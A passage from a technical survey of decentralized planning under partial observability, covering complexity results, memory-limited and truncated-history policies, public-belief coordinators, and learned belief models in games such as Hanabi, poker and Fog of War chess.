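Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, tested policies with very little memory on two small benchmarks and the two largest in a standard collection. Their method improves one agent's policy at a time, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the model. Reactive policies did surprisingly well on the larger problems. In a 50-step task where two agents push boxes, they scored 1,112.67, compared with 1,209.80 for the best search over longer histories. In a 100-step Mars rover task, they scored 252.63, slightly more than either of the history-based methods.

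In the tiger problem, which has the fewest states of the four, reactive policies lost 31.77 over 20 steps. Agents with two memory states each earned 27.63, and agents with three earned 31.58, compared with 29.12 for the better of the two history-based methods. Over 100 steps, the history-based result was higher, at 170.91, compared with 120.30 for two memory states and 152.04 for four. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the amount of memory agents need is an important measure of a problem's difficulty, alongside its size, and that the field needs benchmarks that require more memory.

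These results come with weaker guarantees than an exact solution because the method finds a local optimum. The main comparisons use the best of five random starts, with settings tuned for each problem. The method also depends on favouring risky actions with high rewards at first and on changing the policies gradually. Without either, the tiger agents ended up with exactly −2 per step, the reward for listening forever.

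### Agents that do not affect each other

Some problems have a structure that provably reduces the computation needed to solve them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid. They cannot see each other, and their moves sometimes fail. The state consists of the two robots' positions. Transitions are independent if each robot's position changes only through its own actions, and observations are independent if each robot's readings depend only on its own position and actions. The robots still have to coordinate, because the reward depends on both positions.

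If the pooled observations also determine the state, Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each robot must know its own part exactly. Its current position and the time are then a sufficient statistic, because neither its past nor its sensors provide information about the other robot beyond what that robot's known policy already gives. On a 20 by 20 grid with a horizon of 30 steps, a policy is a table of 400 × 30 = 12,000 actions, whereas a general policy would need an entry for every possible sequence of positions.

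This makes the problem NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. The number of possible tables is still exponential, but a computer can store and evaluate any one of them quickly. If there is also a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot only needs to minimise its own expected number of steps to that place, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

| Finite-horizon problem | Complexity |
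|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Team with incomplete observations | NEXP-complete |
| Team whose pooled observations determine the state | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |

The conditions are easy to break. If two robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, their transitions depend on each other. If one robot carries a torch that lights up what the other sees, their observations are no longer independent. If neither robot can sense some of the terrain, their pooled observations no longer determine the state, and Goldman and Zilberstein leave open whether the problem is then any easier than NEXP. Without the independence conditions, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if the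 agents have a goal. The tiger problem meets none of these conditions, because either agent can move the tiger and change how informative the other's next sound is.

### Removing chance

Another simplification is to remove randomness after the start. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each action has only one possible outcome and each state produces only one possible observation, leaving only the initial state uncertain. For example, a robot team might not know in advance which paths through a forest are blocked, but can tell reliably on arrival.

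This helps a single agent a great deal, because each observation rules out states and no new uncertainty enters. For a team, the number of joint histories a planner has to consider can still grow exponentially, because different starting states produce different sequences of observations (You et al.).

Here too, tracking the belief takes less computation than searching for policies. Once all the policies are fixed and deterministic, each starting state leads to one course of events, so a partner has at most as many possible histories as there are possible starting states, however long the episode lasts. Computation grows with episode length again when the planner has to compare many policies.

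You et al. use this structure by improving one agent's policy at a time, as Nair et al. do. With the other policies fixed, each agent faces a deterministic problem, which a specialised planner can solve efficiently. The partners' policies are small automata, so the agent tracks each automaton's current node instead of the full history. The benchmarks You et al. introduce scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. The method does not guarantee the best joint policy.

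### When old evidence fades

Even with random outcomes, an agent may not need its whole history. In the previous section's example, an agent started with a badly wrong belief about the tiger and was nearly right after four matching sounds. If recent observations always correct old errors this way, the agent can forget everything before some point, start from an arbitrary belief there, and update it with the observations since.

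Golowich and colleagues give a condition under which this works for one agent. A problem is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about the state, the distributions of observations they imply differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. Both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, γ is 0.5. For an agent listening to the tiger, it is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The condition is attractive because it restricts only the sensors, which a builder can often improve, and places no limits on how the environment changes, which is often outside the builder's control.

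Under this condition, Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected error from forgetting shrinks exponentially with the number of steps remembered. The planner therefore needs only a short window of recent steps, and can make a table with one entry for each possible window. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

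The theorem's guarantee is too weak to use for choosing a window length. The detailed proof guarantees only that each step multiplies a measure of the error by 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰. With γ = 0.5, halving that measure would take about twelve trillion steps. Real sensors usually correct errors far faster, but a builder has to measure how fast by experiment.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces this condition with a weaker one that is easier to check. A problem is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Over enough recent steps, at least one guess was almost certainly right. Which guess was right is unknown, so the planner stores a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, along with the recent actions, observations and guesses.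 This gives a good approximation even when the true belief depends on the entire history. Finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

The number of windows can still be very large. With ρ = 0.5, a horizon of 100, rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed total loss of 1, the formula of Dobson and colleagues gives a window of 43 steps. A problem with only two states, three actions and two observations would then have up to 12⁴³ windows, or about 10⁴⁶. Also, ρ cannot exceed the number of possible observations divided by the number of states. If one of the ten robots on the grid sees only its own cell, ρ for the joint positions is at most 400 in 10²⁶, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful.

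### Lower bounds that have lost their support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasi-polynomial time is about the best possible for observable problems. This lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. (3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them.) Their result that it is not enough for each pair of states to produce clearly different observations also assumes this hypothesis. Dobson and colleagues apply the quasi-polynomial lower bound to decodable problems under the same assumption.

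The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that an OpenAI model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). Anthropic published a second refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and Lance Fortnow discussed the news in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The lower bounds for observable and decodable problems relied on the hypothesis, so they are no longer established, and faster planners for these problems may exist.

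The refutation does not supply such a planner, though. A proof of the original bound has to turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a planning problem of size about 2 to the power √n. A polynomial-time planner would then solve 3-SAT in time 2 to the power of some multiple of √n, which is far faster than the new algorithm. Neither the planning algorithms nor the PSPACE and NEXP results relied on the hypothesis. Dec-POMDPs are still NEXP-complete, so they still provably have no general polynomial-time algorithm.

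### Truncated histories in teams

Forgetting is harder to justify for a team, because each agent has to track what its partners know as well as the state. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), Jordan and Kamgarpour write that earlier results suggest informative observations are not enough here, since agents that see different things may form inconsistent beliefs. One remedy is to make the agents share information. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent RL with (Quasi-)Efficiency* (2023), Liu and Zhang use sharing, compress what all agents know in common, and rely on γ-observability. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the complexity of sharing-based methods still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

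Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, shorten the private histories too. Each agent keeps only the last ℓ pieces of shared information and the last ℓ pieces of its private information. They assume older information loses its influence on the belief that follows from shared information, each agent's private belief about the others, and what becomes shared next. Under this assumption, any equilibrium of the shortened game (a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own) is an approximate equilibrium of the full game.

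In their worked example, the first two influences shrink by a factor α with each extra step of memory, and the third is absent. Their formula then limits what an agent could gain by deviating to

10 r αˡ / (1 − δ)²

where r is the largest possible reward in one step, δ is the discount factor and the exponent l stands for ℓ. With r = 1, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, a window of 14 steps brings this below 0.1, or 1 per cent of the largest possible total. With α = 0.9, it takes 88 steps.

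Evidence fades here for a different reason than in the work of Golowich and colleagues. In this example, the environment's current state must have little effect on its next state. A tiger that stays put while the agents listen would not meet this condition. Very informative signals actually make α larger. Sang and Maheshwari also assume that beliefs based on shared information do not depend on the players' strategies. This excludes games such as Hanabi, in which the meaning of a hint depends on the partners' conventions.

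The shortened game is finite but can still be enormous. Its solution gives each agent a rule that maps every possible window of its private observations to an action. With two possible private observations per step, three actions and a window of 14 steps, each agent has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 full windows and 3¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible rules for them.

Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid the growth in computation that comes with adding agents by assuming that evidence fades and that transitions and observations are independent. Evidence fades if each new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 20 per cent, 21 steps reduce the difference to less than 1 per cent of its original size. They also require a reward structure that a shared team reward always satisfies, and learning that visits the relevant windows of recent history often enough.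 Each agent can then learn from its own recent history, without communication, and the team reaches an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time.

For the ten robots on the grid, independence would reduce the joint belief from 10²⁶ numbers to 4,000. Whether independence holds depends on details such as what happens when two robots meet. Their movements can still be independent if a collision only reduces the team's reward, but not if one robot can block another's path.

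## Keeping one belief that all agents share

A team that trains together can avoid nested beliefs by using a public belief, based only on information all the agents share, such as the cards on the table or the moves so far. But an agent that acted on the public belief alone would ignore any information that only it can see.

### A coordinator that sees only what everyone sees

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) solves this problem with an imaginary coordinator. In its smallest example, two agents each choose once between two actions. Each agent sees a shared signal and a private one, and every signal has two possible values. A policy fixes an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 16² = 256.

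The coordinator sees the shared signal but neither private one. It gives each agent a rule that maps each value of the agent's private signal to an action, rather than choosing the actions directly, because the best action may depend on a private signal. Each agent has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs, and the coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the shared signal. This takes 32 evaluations instead of 256. The search still finds the best pair of policies, because every pair of policies corresponds to one choice of rules for each value of the shared signal, and vice versa.

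Over many steps, the coordinator repeats the following cycle:

1. It holds a public belief, which covers the environment state and every agent's private information.
2. It chooses one rule for each agent, based on this belief.
3. Each agent applies its rule to its own private information and acts.
4. Some new information becomes public, such as the actions themselves.
5. The coordinator updates the public belief with Bayes' rule, using the rules it has just issued.

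The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Its hidden state consists of the environment state and all the agents' private information, its actions are sets of rules, and its observations are whatever becomes public. The public belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for the coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the agents can act optimally using only the public belief and their own private information, without the full record of what they have shared. Improving one agent at a time, as Nair and colleagues do, could not establish this, because an agent may need the whole record to predict a partner whose policy uses it. The agents can do without the record only when they all switch to the public belief together.

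*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies this as an exact reduction, meaning that a theorem guarantees that both problems have the same values and solutions.

An agent can also work out private beliefs from the public one without any nesting. To get its own belief, it keeps only the cases in the public belief that match what it has seen. It can do the same for each thing its partner might have seen, which gives the belief the partner would then hold.

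The agents don't need a separate coordinator when they act. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) describes each player as carrying an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same rules. This works only if the agents have agreed on everything beforehand, including how to break ties, so it doesn't help them coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

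How much work the coordinator saves depends on how much the agents share. In the two-agent tiger problem, they share only the number of steps that have passed. The coordinator has 9 pairs of rules to choose from at the first step, 81 at the second, when each agent has heard one sound, and 6,561 at the third. It never observes anything, so it has to choose all three pairs in advance. That gives 9 × 81 × 6,561 = 4,782,969 possible plans, the same as the number of joint policies in the previous section's table.

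Now suppose each agent learns its partner's sounds and actions one step late. Then only each agent's latest sound is private, so the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of rules at every step after the first, however long the episode lasts. Nayyar and colleagues' model covers this kind of delay, as well as agents that share everything at fixed intervals or share only their actions.

### What an action reveals

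If the agents can see each other's actions, the coordinator's update uses them too. Suppose each of two players holds a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and sees only its own. Player 1 chooses A, which earns the team 2 points, or B, which earns nothing. Player 2 sees this choice and then says whether the two cards have the same colour. A correct answer earns 10 points. The coordinator has four possible rules for player 1:

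| Rule for player 1 | Public probability of red after A | After B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | does not occur | 7 |
| Always B | does not occur | 0.5 | 5 |
| A with red, B with black | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| B with red, A with black | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The update removes every card for which the rule prescribes a different action from the one observed, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Under the third rule, a player with a black card would have chosen B, so seeing A leaves only red. Under "always A", seeing A removes no cards. What an action reveals therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

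The two best rules each give up one point on average to send a signal worth five points. The players must use the same rule. If player 1 follows one and player 2 assumes the other, player 2 always answers wrongly and the team averages one point.

Learning agents need to try new actions, but random exploration makes their actions less reliable as signals to their partners. If player 1 follows the third rule but picks the other action one time in ten, seeing A makes red only 90 per cent likely.

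### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the public belief to two-player Hanabi. The game uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards that only the other player can see. Together they try to build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point for every card they add, up to 25. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

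- Give a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. At least one card must match, and the hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card and draw a new one, which recovers a token.
- Play a card and draw a new one. If the card doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses a life, and the third such mistake ends the game.

Completing a pile also recovers a token. Once someone draws the last card, each player has one more turn.

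At the start there are 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many for an exact belief. The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, instead keeps a separate distribution for each of the ten card positions. With 25 kinds of card, that is about 250 numbers. For each position, the weight of a card is the product of three factors:

- the number of copies that are not yet on the table or in the discards;
- 1 if the hints so far allow the card in that position, and 0 if they rule it out;
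- a factor for how well the card explains the players' actions.

The cards aren't quite independent, since two positions can't both hold the only red 5, but separate distributions treat them as if they were. BAD partly corrects for this by subtracting the expected number of copies in other positions from the number unaccounted for. If two copies of a card are unaccounted for and the other positions hold 0.5 of a copy on average, the count becomes 1.5. Each correction changes the other positions' distributions, so BAD repeats the process up to 100 times.

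BAD estimates the factor for actions by sampling. After each action, it draws possible hands from the public belief and checks which action the current rule would have produced for each. For example, suppose the partner's newest card is a red 1 in 100 samples and a red 4 in another 100, and the rule produces the observed action in 75 of the red 1 samples and 5 of the red 4 samples. BAD multiplies the weight of the red 1 by 0.75 and that of the red 4 by 0.05, so the red 1 becomes 15 times likelier relative to the red 4. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final test. They also mixed in 1 per cent of the belief based on hints and card counts alone, so that a mistaken inference couldn't rule out a card.

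BAD chooses its rules with a neural network. Given the public information and one hand the acting player might see, the network outputs a probability for each action. The players agree on a series of random seeds before the game. Using the same seed, both draw the same action for every possible hand, and these actions together make up one complete rule. The team can therefore explore new rules at random while both players know which rule is being used. Neither player has to compute the whole rule, because the update needs it only for the sampled hands.

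BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of them. Earlier learning agents had scored about nine points less, and the best hand-written program averaged 23.37. Foerster and colleagues also trained a recurrent network whose input included a belief based only on hints and card counts. It averaged 23.919 points, with 47.5 per cent perfect games, so most of BAD's improvement over earlier learning agents did not come from interpreting actions. BAD's network has no recurrent memory, since the public belief contains the relevant history.

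The public belief had about 40 per cent less uncertainty about the cards than a belief based on the literal hints and card counts, because it also accounted for the players' conventions. For example, when one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next more than 80 per cent of the time, whatever its colour.

These were the best results at the time. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports 24.654 points and a perfect score in 77.5 per cent of games for Ataraxos, which samples hands from a trained belief network.

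### Storing a choice among too many rules

The approximations that let BAD play Hanabi hurt its performance in small games. Sokota and colleagues report that it fails to find the best policy even in a game small enough to solve by checking every policy. Their algorithm, CAPI, computes exact public beliefs and handles the number of rules differently.

In a trading game used to test CAPI, two players each receive one of 12 items, take turns saying one of 12 words, and then privately request one of 144 possible exchanges. They score only if both request the exchange of the items they hold. At the request stage, each player's rule assigns an exchange to each of up to 12 possible items, so there are up to 144²⁴ pairs of rules, or about 6 × 10⁵¹. CAPI instead stores a separate distribution over exchanges for each player and item, which takes 144 × 2 × 12 = 3,456 numbers. In general, with N players,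 |A| actions and |S| private situations per player, this reduces the storage from |A|^(N|S|) to |A| × N × |S|.

This compact form can't represent every preference among rules. In the two-card game, an ideal learner might give equal weight to the two informative rules. But the compact form gives each card's action its own distribution, so giving A and B equal probability for both colours also produces one of the uninformative rules, "always A" or "always B", half the time. Learning can then settle on a poor compromise. To counter this, CAPI draws many candidate rules at each decision. It adds each candidate's expected reward to the estimated value of the public beliefs that could follow, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

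CAPI found an optimal policy for the trading game in 30 of 32 runs. In a small version of bridge with more than 50,000 states, it did so in 18 of 32. Five methods that learn without a public belief never found an optimal policy for either game. But CAPI can't handle Hanabi, so neither algorithm is both accurate on small games and usable on large ones.

### The same belief between opponents

In poker, the players have opposed interests, so one coordinator can't issue rules to both. Sang and Maheshwari instead give each player its own virtual player, which sees only the shared information and chooses a rule.

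*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simple card game. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and take turns to fold, call or raise. Suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, which takes 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players can then update the probability of each card in each hand, which takes 104 numbers. This game is strategically the same as the original, but neither player has any private information. A program can search ahead through public beliefs, much as a chess program searches through positions.

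A real opponent doesn't announce its strategy, but DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, can play without guessing it (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). The program keeps a distribution over the hands it could itself be holding and updates it with Bayes' rule after each of its own actions. For each hand the opponent could be holding, it keeps a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with that hand. At each decision, DeepStack searches a few actions ahead for a strategy that respects these limits.

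Beyond that depth, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth. Its inputs are the public cards, the size of the pot and a distribution over each player's hands. The opponent's distribution comes from the candidate strategies in DeepStack's search, so the method still works without the opponent's real strategy. DeepStack beat professional players in a study of 44,000 hands.

DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated situations, with help from hand-designed features. ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, learns from the public beliefs that arise when it plays against itself. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.069.

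Unlike DeepStack, ReBeL assumes a strategy for the opponent to compute a public belief. This can make its play easy to exploit. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where any win or loss involving scissors counts double, the best strategy is to play rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each, and scissors 20 per cent. If a program calculates 40.01 per cent for the opponent's rock and 39.99 per cent for its paper, always playing paper looks like a good reply, but an opponent who expected this would always play scissors. ReBeL guards against this by assuming the strategies from a randomly chosen iteration of its calculation. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network and enough iterations, ReBeL's play is on average close to an equilibrium, even though it doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

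### Where the hidden information becomes too large

A hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. With three actions, there are 3¹³²⁶ possible rules for which action to take with each hand, a number with 633 digits. Poker programs store a probability for each action with each hand, fewer than 4,000 numbers, and improve these gradually instead of searching through the rules.

This is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, because any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, but it isn't safe for a team. In the two-card game, mixing the two best rules equally makes player 1 choose at random with either card. If player 2 sees only the action and not which rule produced it, the action reveals nothing about the card, and the average score falls from 11 to 6. The team needs a shared seed or some other way to agree on a single rule.

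Even the compact form needs an entry for every possible private situation. Brown and colleagues point out that the input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of these situations, which makes the method intractable for games such as reconnaissance blind chess, where the players have very little information in common. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos to play it, report more than 10³³ possible configurations, which is too many for any computer to store a probability for each.

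In Fog of War chess, a public belief can become unmanageable even when each player's own uncertainty is manageable. Players see only the squares their pieces could legally move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm say in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) that a player usually has to consider at most about a million positions, though the number can reach 10⁹. A public belief must also include the positions the opponent might consider possible in each of these, the positions the player might consider possible in each of those, and so on. The paper gives an example of two quite different openings connected by nine levels of this reasoning. The full set can contain 10¹⁸ positions, compared with at most 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em.

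Their program, Obscuro, never computes this set. It works as follows:

1. It lists every position that is consistent with its own observations.
2. It draws up to a few hundred of them at random and adds them to the calculations it saved from the previous move.
3. It removes any saved position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out.
4. It calculates an approximate equilibrium for the remaining game while searching further ahead, until its time runs out.
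5. It picks a move from the resulting strategy, choosing among at most three candidates.

Some older programs for hidden-information chess assume that the opponent sees the whole board, which rules out bluffing. Obscuro reasons about what the opponent doesn't know, but only to a limited depth, so it discards some positions. Those positions can occasionally matter to the decision, so Obscuro has no general guarantee of sound play.

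Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked human player. It won 97 of 100 completed games against other people, and scored 85.1 per cent over 1,000 games against the best previous program. It did this on consumer hardware. Much of its strength comes from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that evaluates the positions it reaches. With a much cruder evaluation based on material and visible squares, Obscuro scored 18.1 per cent against the full version, but still scored 55 per cent against the previous program.

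Obscuro relies on Stockfish to evaluate positions, and few other problems have a ready-made evaluator as good. It must also be able to list every position consistent with what it has observed, which would be impossible in Stratego. It samples uniformly from this list, so a position that only a very strange opponent would reach is as likely to enter the search as an ordinary one. Zhang and Sandholm suggest sampling with a model of the opponent's behavior instead.

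## Training a network to predict what is hidden

Unlike Obscuro, a program with a belief network can sample likely positions without first listing every possible one. The network learns from recorded games which positions tend to go with a given history, so the designer also doesn't have to write down T, O or the partner's policy as numbers.

### Learning from games with known answers

The usual procedure has three steps:

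1. Let the agents play many games in a simulator. At each step, record one agent's history and the truth about whatever it could not see.
2. Train a network to predict the truth from the history.
3. Run the network on new histories, where the truth is unavailable, and pass its predictions to the policy or to a search.

In one variant, the policy network itself makes the predictions while it learns to act, and the designer discards them after training. The extra training signal is called an auxiliary loss.

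Step 2 usually maximises the log-likelihood of the truth:

J(φ) = average of log p_φ(x | h) over the recorded steps

Here h is the agent's history, x is the hidden truth and φ is the network's weights. In a long record of moments when the tiger agent has heard "left" twice, the tiger is on the left about 97 per cent of the time. A network that always outputs 0.5 for these moments scores −0.69 on average, and an overconfident one that outputs 0.999 scores −0.21. The best possible average is −0.14, for outputting 0.97, which is the exact belief. Training therefore pushes the network towards the result of Bayes' rule, but only for the policies that played the recorded games, so the partner's policy is still an input, supplied through the data.

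For larger problems, the network predicts the hidden facts one at a time, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | h) = p(x₁ | h) × p(x₂ | x₁, h) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, h)

A Hanabi hand has five cards of 25 kinds, so a full list of possible hands has up to 9.8 million entries. The network instead outputs 25 probabilities for one card at a time. To sample a hand, a program draws the first card from these probabilities, feeds it back into the network to get the probabilities for the second, and so on. Once the program has drawn the only red 5, the network can rule out that card in the remaining positions, which BAD's separate distributions could not do.

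Samples are enough because an agent rarely needs the whole distribution, only averages such as the expected result of a move. The error of an average depends on the number of samples and how much the results vary, but not on how many states are possible. If every result lies between −1 and 1, 1,000 independent samples give a standard error of at most about 0.03, whether there are eight possible states or 10³³. However, drawing more samples doesn't correct errors in the distribution the network has learned.

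### Giving the policy a belief

The simplest way to use a belief network is to add its output to the policy's input. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) does this with a method called Belief-I2Q. The agents first act at random while the environment reveals its true state, so that each agent can train a belief network. After that the state stays hidden, and each agent learns to act from its own observations, its belief and the team reward. This would suit robots that have an overhead camera in the laboratory but not in the building where they will work.

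Their belief network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two halves. During training, an encoder sees the true state s and the history h, and turns them into a distribution q over a short vector z. A decoder then has to reconstruct s from z and h. Training maximises

E[log p(s | h, z)] − KL(q(z | s, h) ‖ p(z))

which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of s. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from a fixed distribution p(z). Without it, the encoder could pass the whole answer through z and the decoder would learn little from the history. After training, the agent discards the encoder, draws several values of z from p(z), decodes each one and averages the results. Different values of z can produce different states, so one history can lead to several answers.

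Pritz and Leung train agents to act by adapting an earlier algorithm, I2Q, in which each agent values its actions as if its partners will respond in the best possible way. This limits the damage from partners that are still making mistakes, but it requires an environment in which a joint action always has the same outcome.

They tested the method in four grid worlds:

- In Oracle, one of three corners holds a treasure. Visiting the fourth corner reveals which one, for a single step.
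- In Gathering, agents collect scattered treasures and see only the area around the team's members.
- In Escape Room, agents uncover a map as they explore, collect keys and unlock an exit.
- In HoneyComb, ten agents start in the middle of a field with six reward sites. Two sites pay more, and only two agents know which. Agents that reach the same site earn a bonus, so the informed pair has to lead the others.

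Belief-I2Q was compared with versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning that use recurrent memory instead of a belief. Hysteretic Q-learning learns more slowly from disappointing results than from good ones, because a partner may have caused the disappointing ones. Averaged over three random seeds, Belief-I2Q ended with higher rewards than both methods in Oracle, Gathering and Escape Room. It learned faster in Oracle and Escape Room but more slowly in Gathering.

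The experiment used only three seeds. The recurrent agents also never saw the true state, even in training, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a belief from the benefit of the extra data. Recurrent agents trained with an auxiliary loss on the same recorded states would have been a closer comparison.

All three methods did poorly in HoneyComb. Pritz and Leung trace their own method's failure to the random behaviour on which they trained the belief network. Two of the six sites are better, so before any evidence each site has a one in three chance of being one of them. If the informed agents wander at random, their movements carry no information, and the correct probability stays at one in three. The network can learn this perfectly and still be useless once the informed agents learn to head for the better sites, because their movements then show which sites are better but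 the network has finished training. This is the same mistake as updating an exact belief with an outdated partner policy, but it is easier to miss because the policy appears nowhere in the code.

### Nested beliefs and diffusion models

Moreno and colleagues train networks to predict what other agents believe. After each game, the training procedure has every player's history. To find out what its partner believed, an agent runs its own belief network on the partner's history and draws K samples of the state. It then trains another network to predict this whole group of samples from the agent's own history.

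The samples have to be kept together. In the growl game described earlier, the second player hears whether the tiger growled but not from which side. A single sample from the first player's belief is "left" half the time, with or without a growl. Ten samples always agree after a growl, but after silence they all agree only about once in 500 games. Agents solved the game when trained with ten samples but failed when trained with one.

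Moreno and colleagues also used a larger game in which two players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid, then score based on what each has collected. Agents that predicted what the opponent had collected beat both similar agents without a trained belief and agents that predicted the opponent's actions and observations. Agents with level-1 beliefs did better than agents with level-0 beliefs, but again only with ten samples per group. The computation grows as (nK)ˡ for n players, K samples and level l. For two players and ten samples, that is on the order of 20 at level 1 and 400 at level 2.

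A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can also represent several possible states. In *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) add random noise to true states and train a network to remove it, given an agent's history. To make a prediction, the agent starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until the result stops changing. The paper proves that if the network is perfectly trained, the points where this process settles are exactly the states consistent with the history.

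In a small test, four sensors look for one target in four areas. A sensor that doesn't see the target in its own two areas is left with two possibilities, and its network converged on those two. The true state was the only possibility that all four sensors had in common. With 25 sensors and two targets, the networks were less accurate. Each sensor's results were slightly off from the true states, by different amounts, so the sensors no longer had any result in common.

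To fix this, Wang and colleagues let the agents take turns removing noise from the same estimate, each using its own history. This brings the estimate close to the true state if the agents' pooled observations determine it, but every turn requires a message. In SMACv2, a benchmark of StarCraft battles, taking turns roughly halved the mean squared error in new games. Generalisation was a bigger problem, since the error in new games was about twelve times the error on the training data, going by the signal-to-noise ratios they report for single agents. Training on five times as much data cut the error in new games by almost three quarters, but it was still far above the training error.

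### Predictions used only in training

BEPAL, a 2026 method from Huang, Khan and colleagues, in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, uses prediction as an auxiliary loss. Each agent has a recurrent network and sends its memory vector to its teammates. During training, a decoder tries to work out hidden facts from the memory vector, such as where the other agents are and what they will do next. The total loss is

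L = L_RL + λ L_aux

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the mean squared error of the predictions and λ sets their weight. The predictions give the network feedback at every step, even when rewards are rare. The designer removes the decoder before the agents go into use, so the method adds no computation then.

Huang and colleagues added this loss to two existing communication methods in four environments, and performance improved every time, though by widely varying amounts. Five predators that broadcast to the whole team took an average of 17.65 steps to find a stationary prey with the loss and 39.15 without it. Predators that communicated more selectively took 18.87 steps with the loss and 25.39 without it. In a simulated warehouse, all the agents first imitated a hand-written teacher. After the teacher was gone, the broadcasting agents' reward fell to 0.04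 without the loss but reached 14.11 with it. The selective agents did nearly as well without the loss (12.29) as with it (13.27).

They also report that agents did better when their predictions were more accurate. That is weak evidence that good predictions cause good play, because both tend to improve during training. The comparisons with and without the loss are more convincing.

Training with mean squared error doesn't produce a real belief. If the prey is equally likely to be in either of two corners, the prediction with the lowest expected error is halfway between them. This may matter little in BEPAL, because the policy takes the memory vector as input, not the decoded prediction. It would matter if a search treated the prediction as a possible state.

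### Learned Belief Search

A search needs complete possible states to play forward from. SPARTA, an earlier method for Hanabi, found them with an exact belief. It starts from a policy that both players know. On its turn, the searching player samples hands it might hold, tries each action with each hand, and simulates the rest of the game with the known policy. It departs from that policy only if another action scores better by a set margin. Maintaining the exact belief takes the most computation, because SPARTA has to check, for every hand the player might hold, whether the partner would have taken the same actions.

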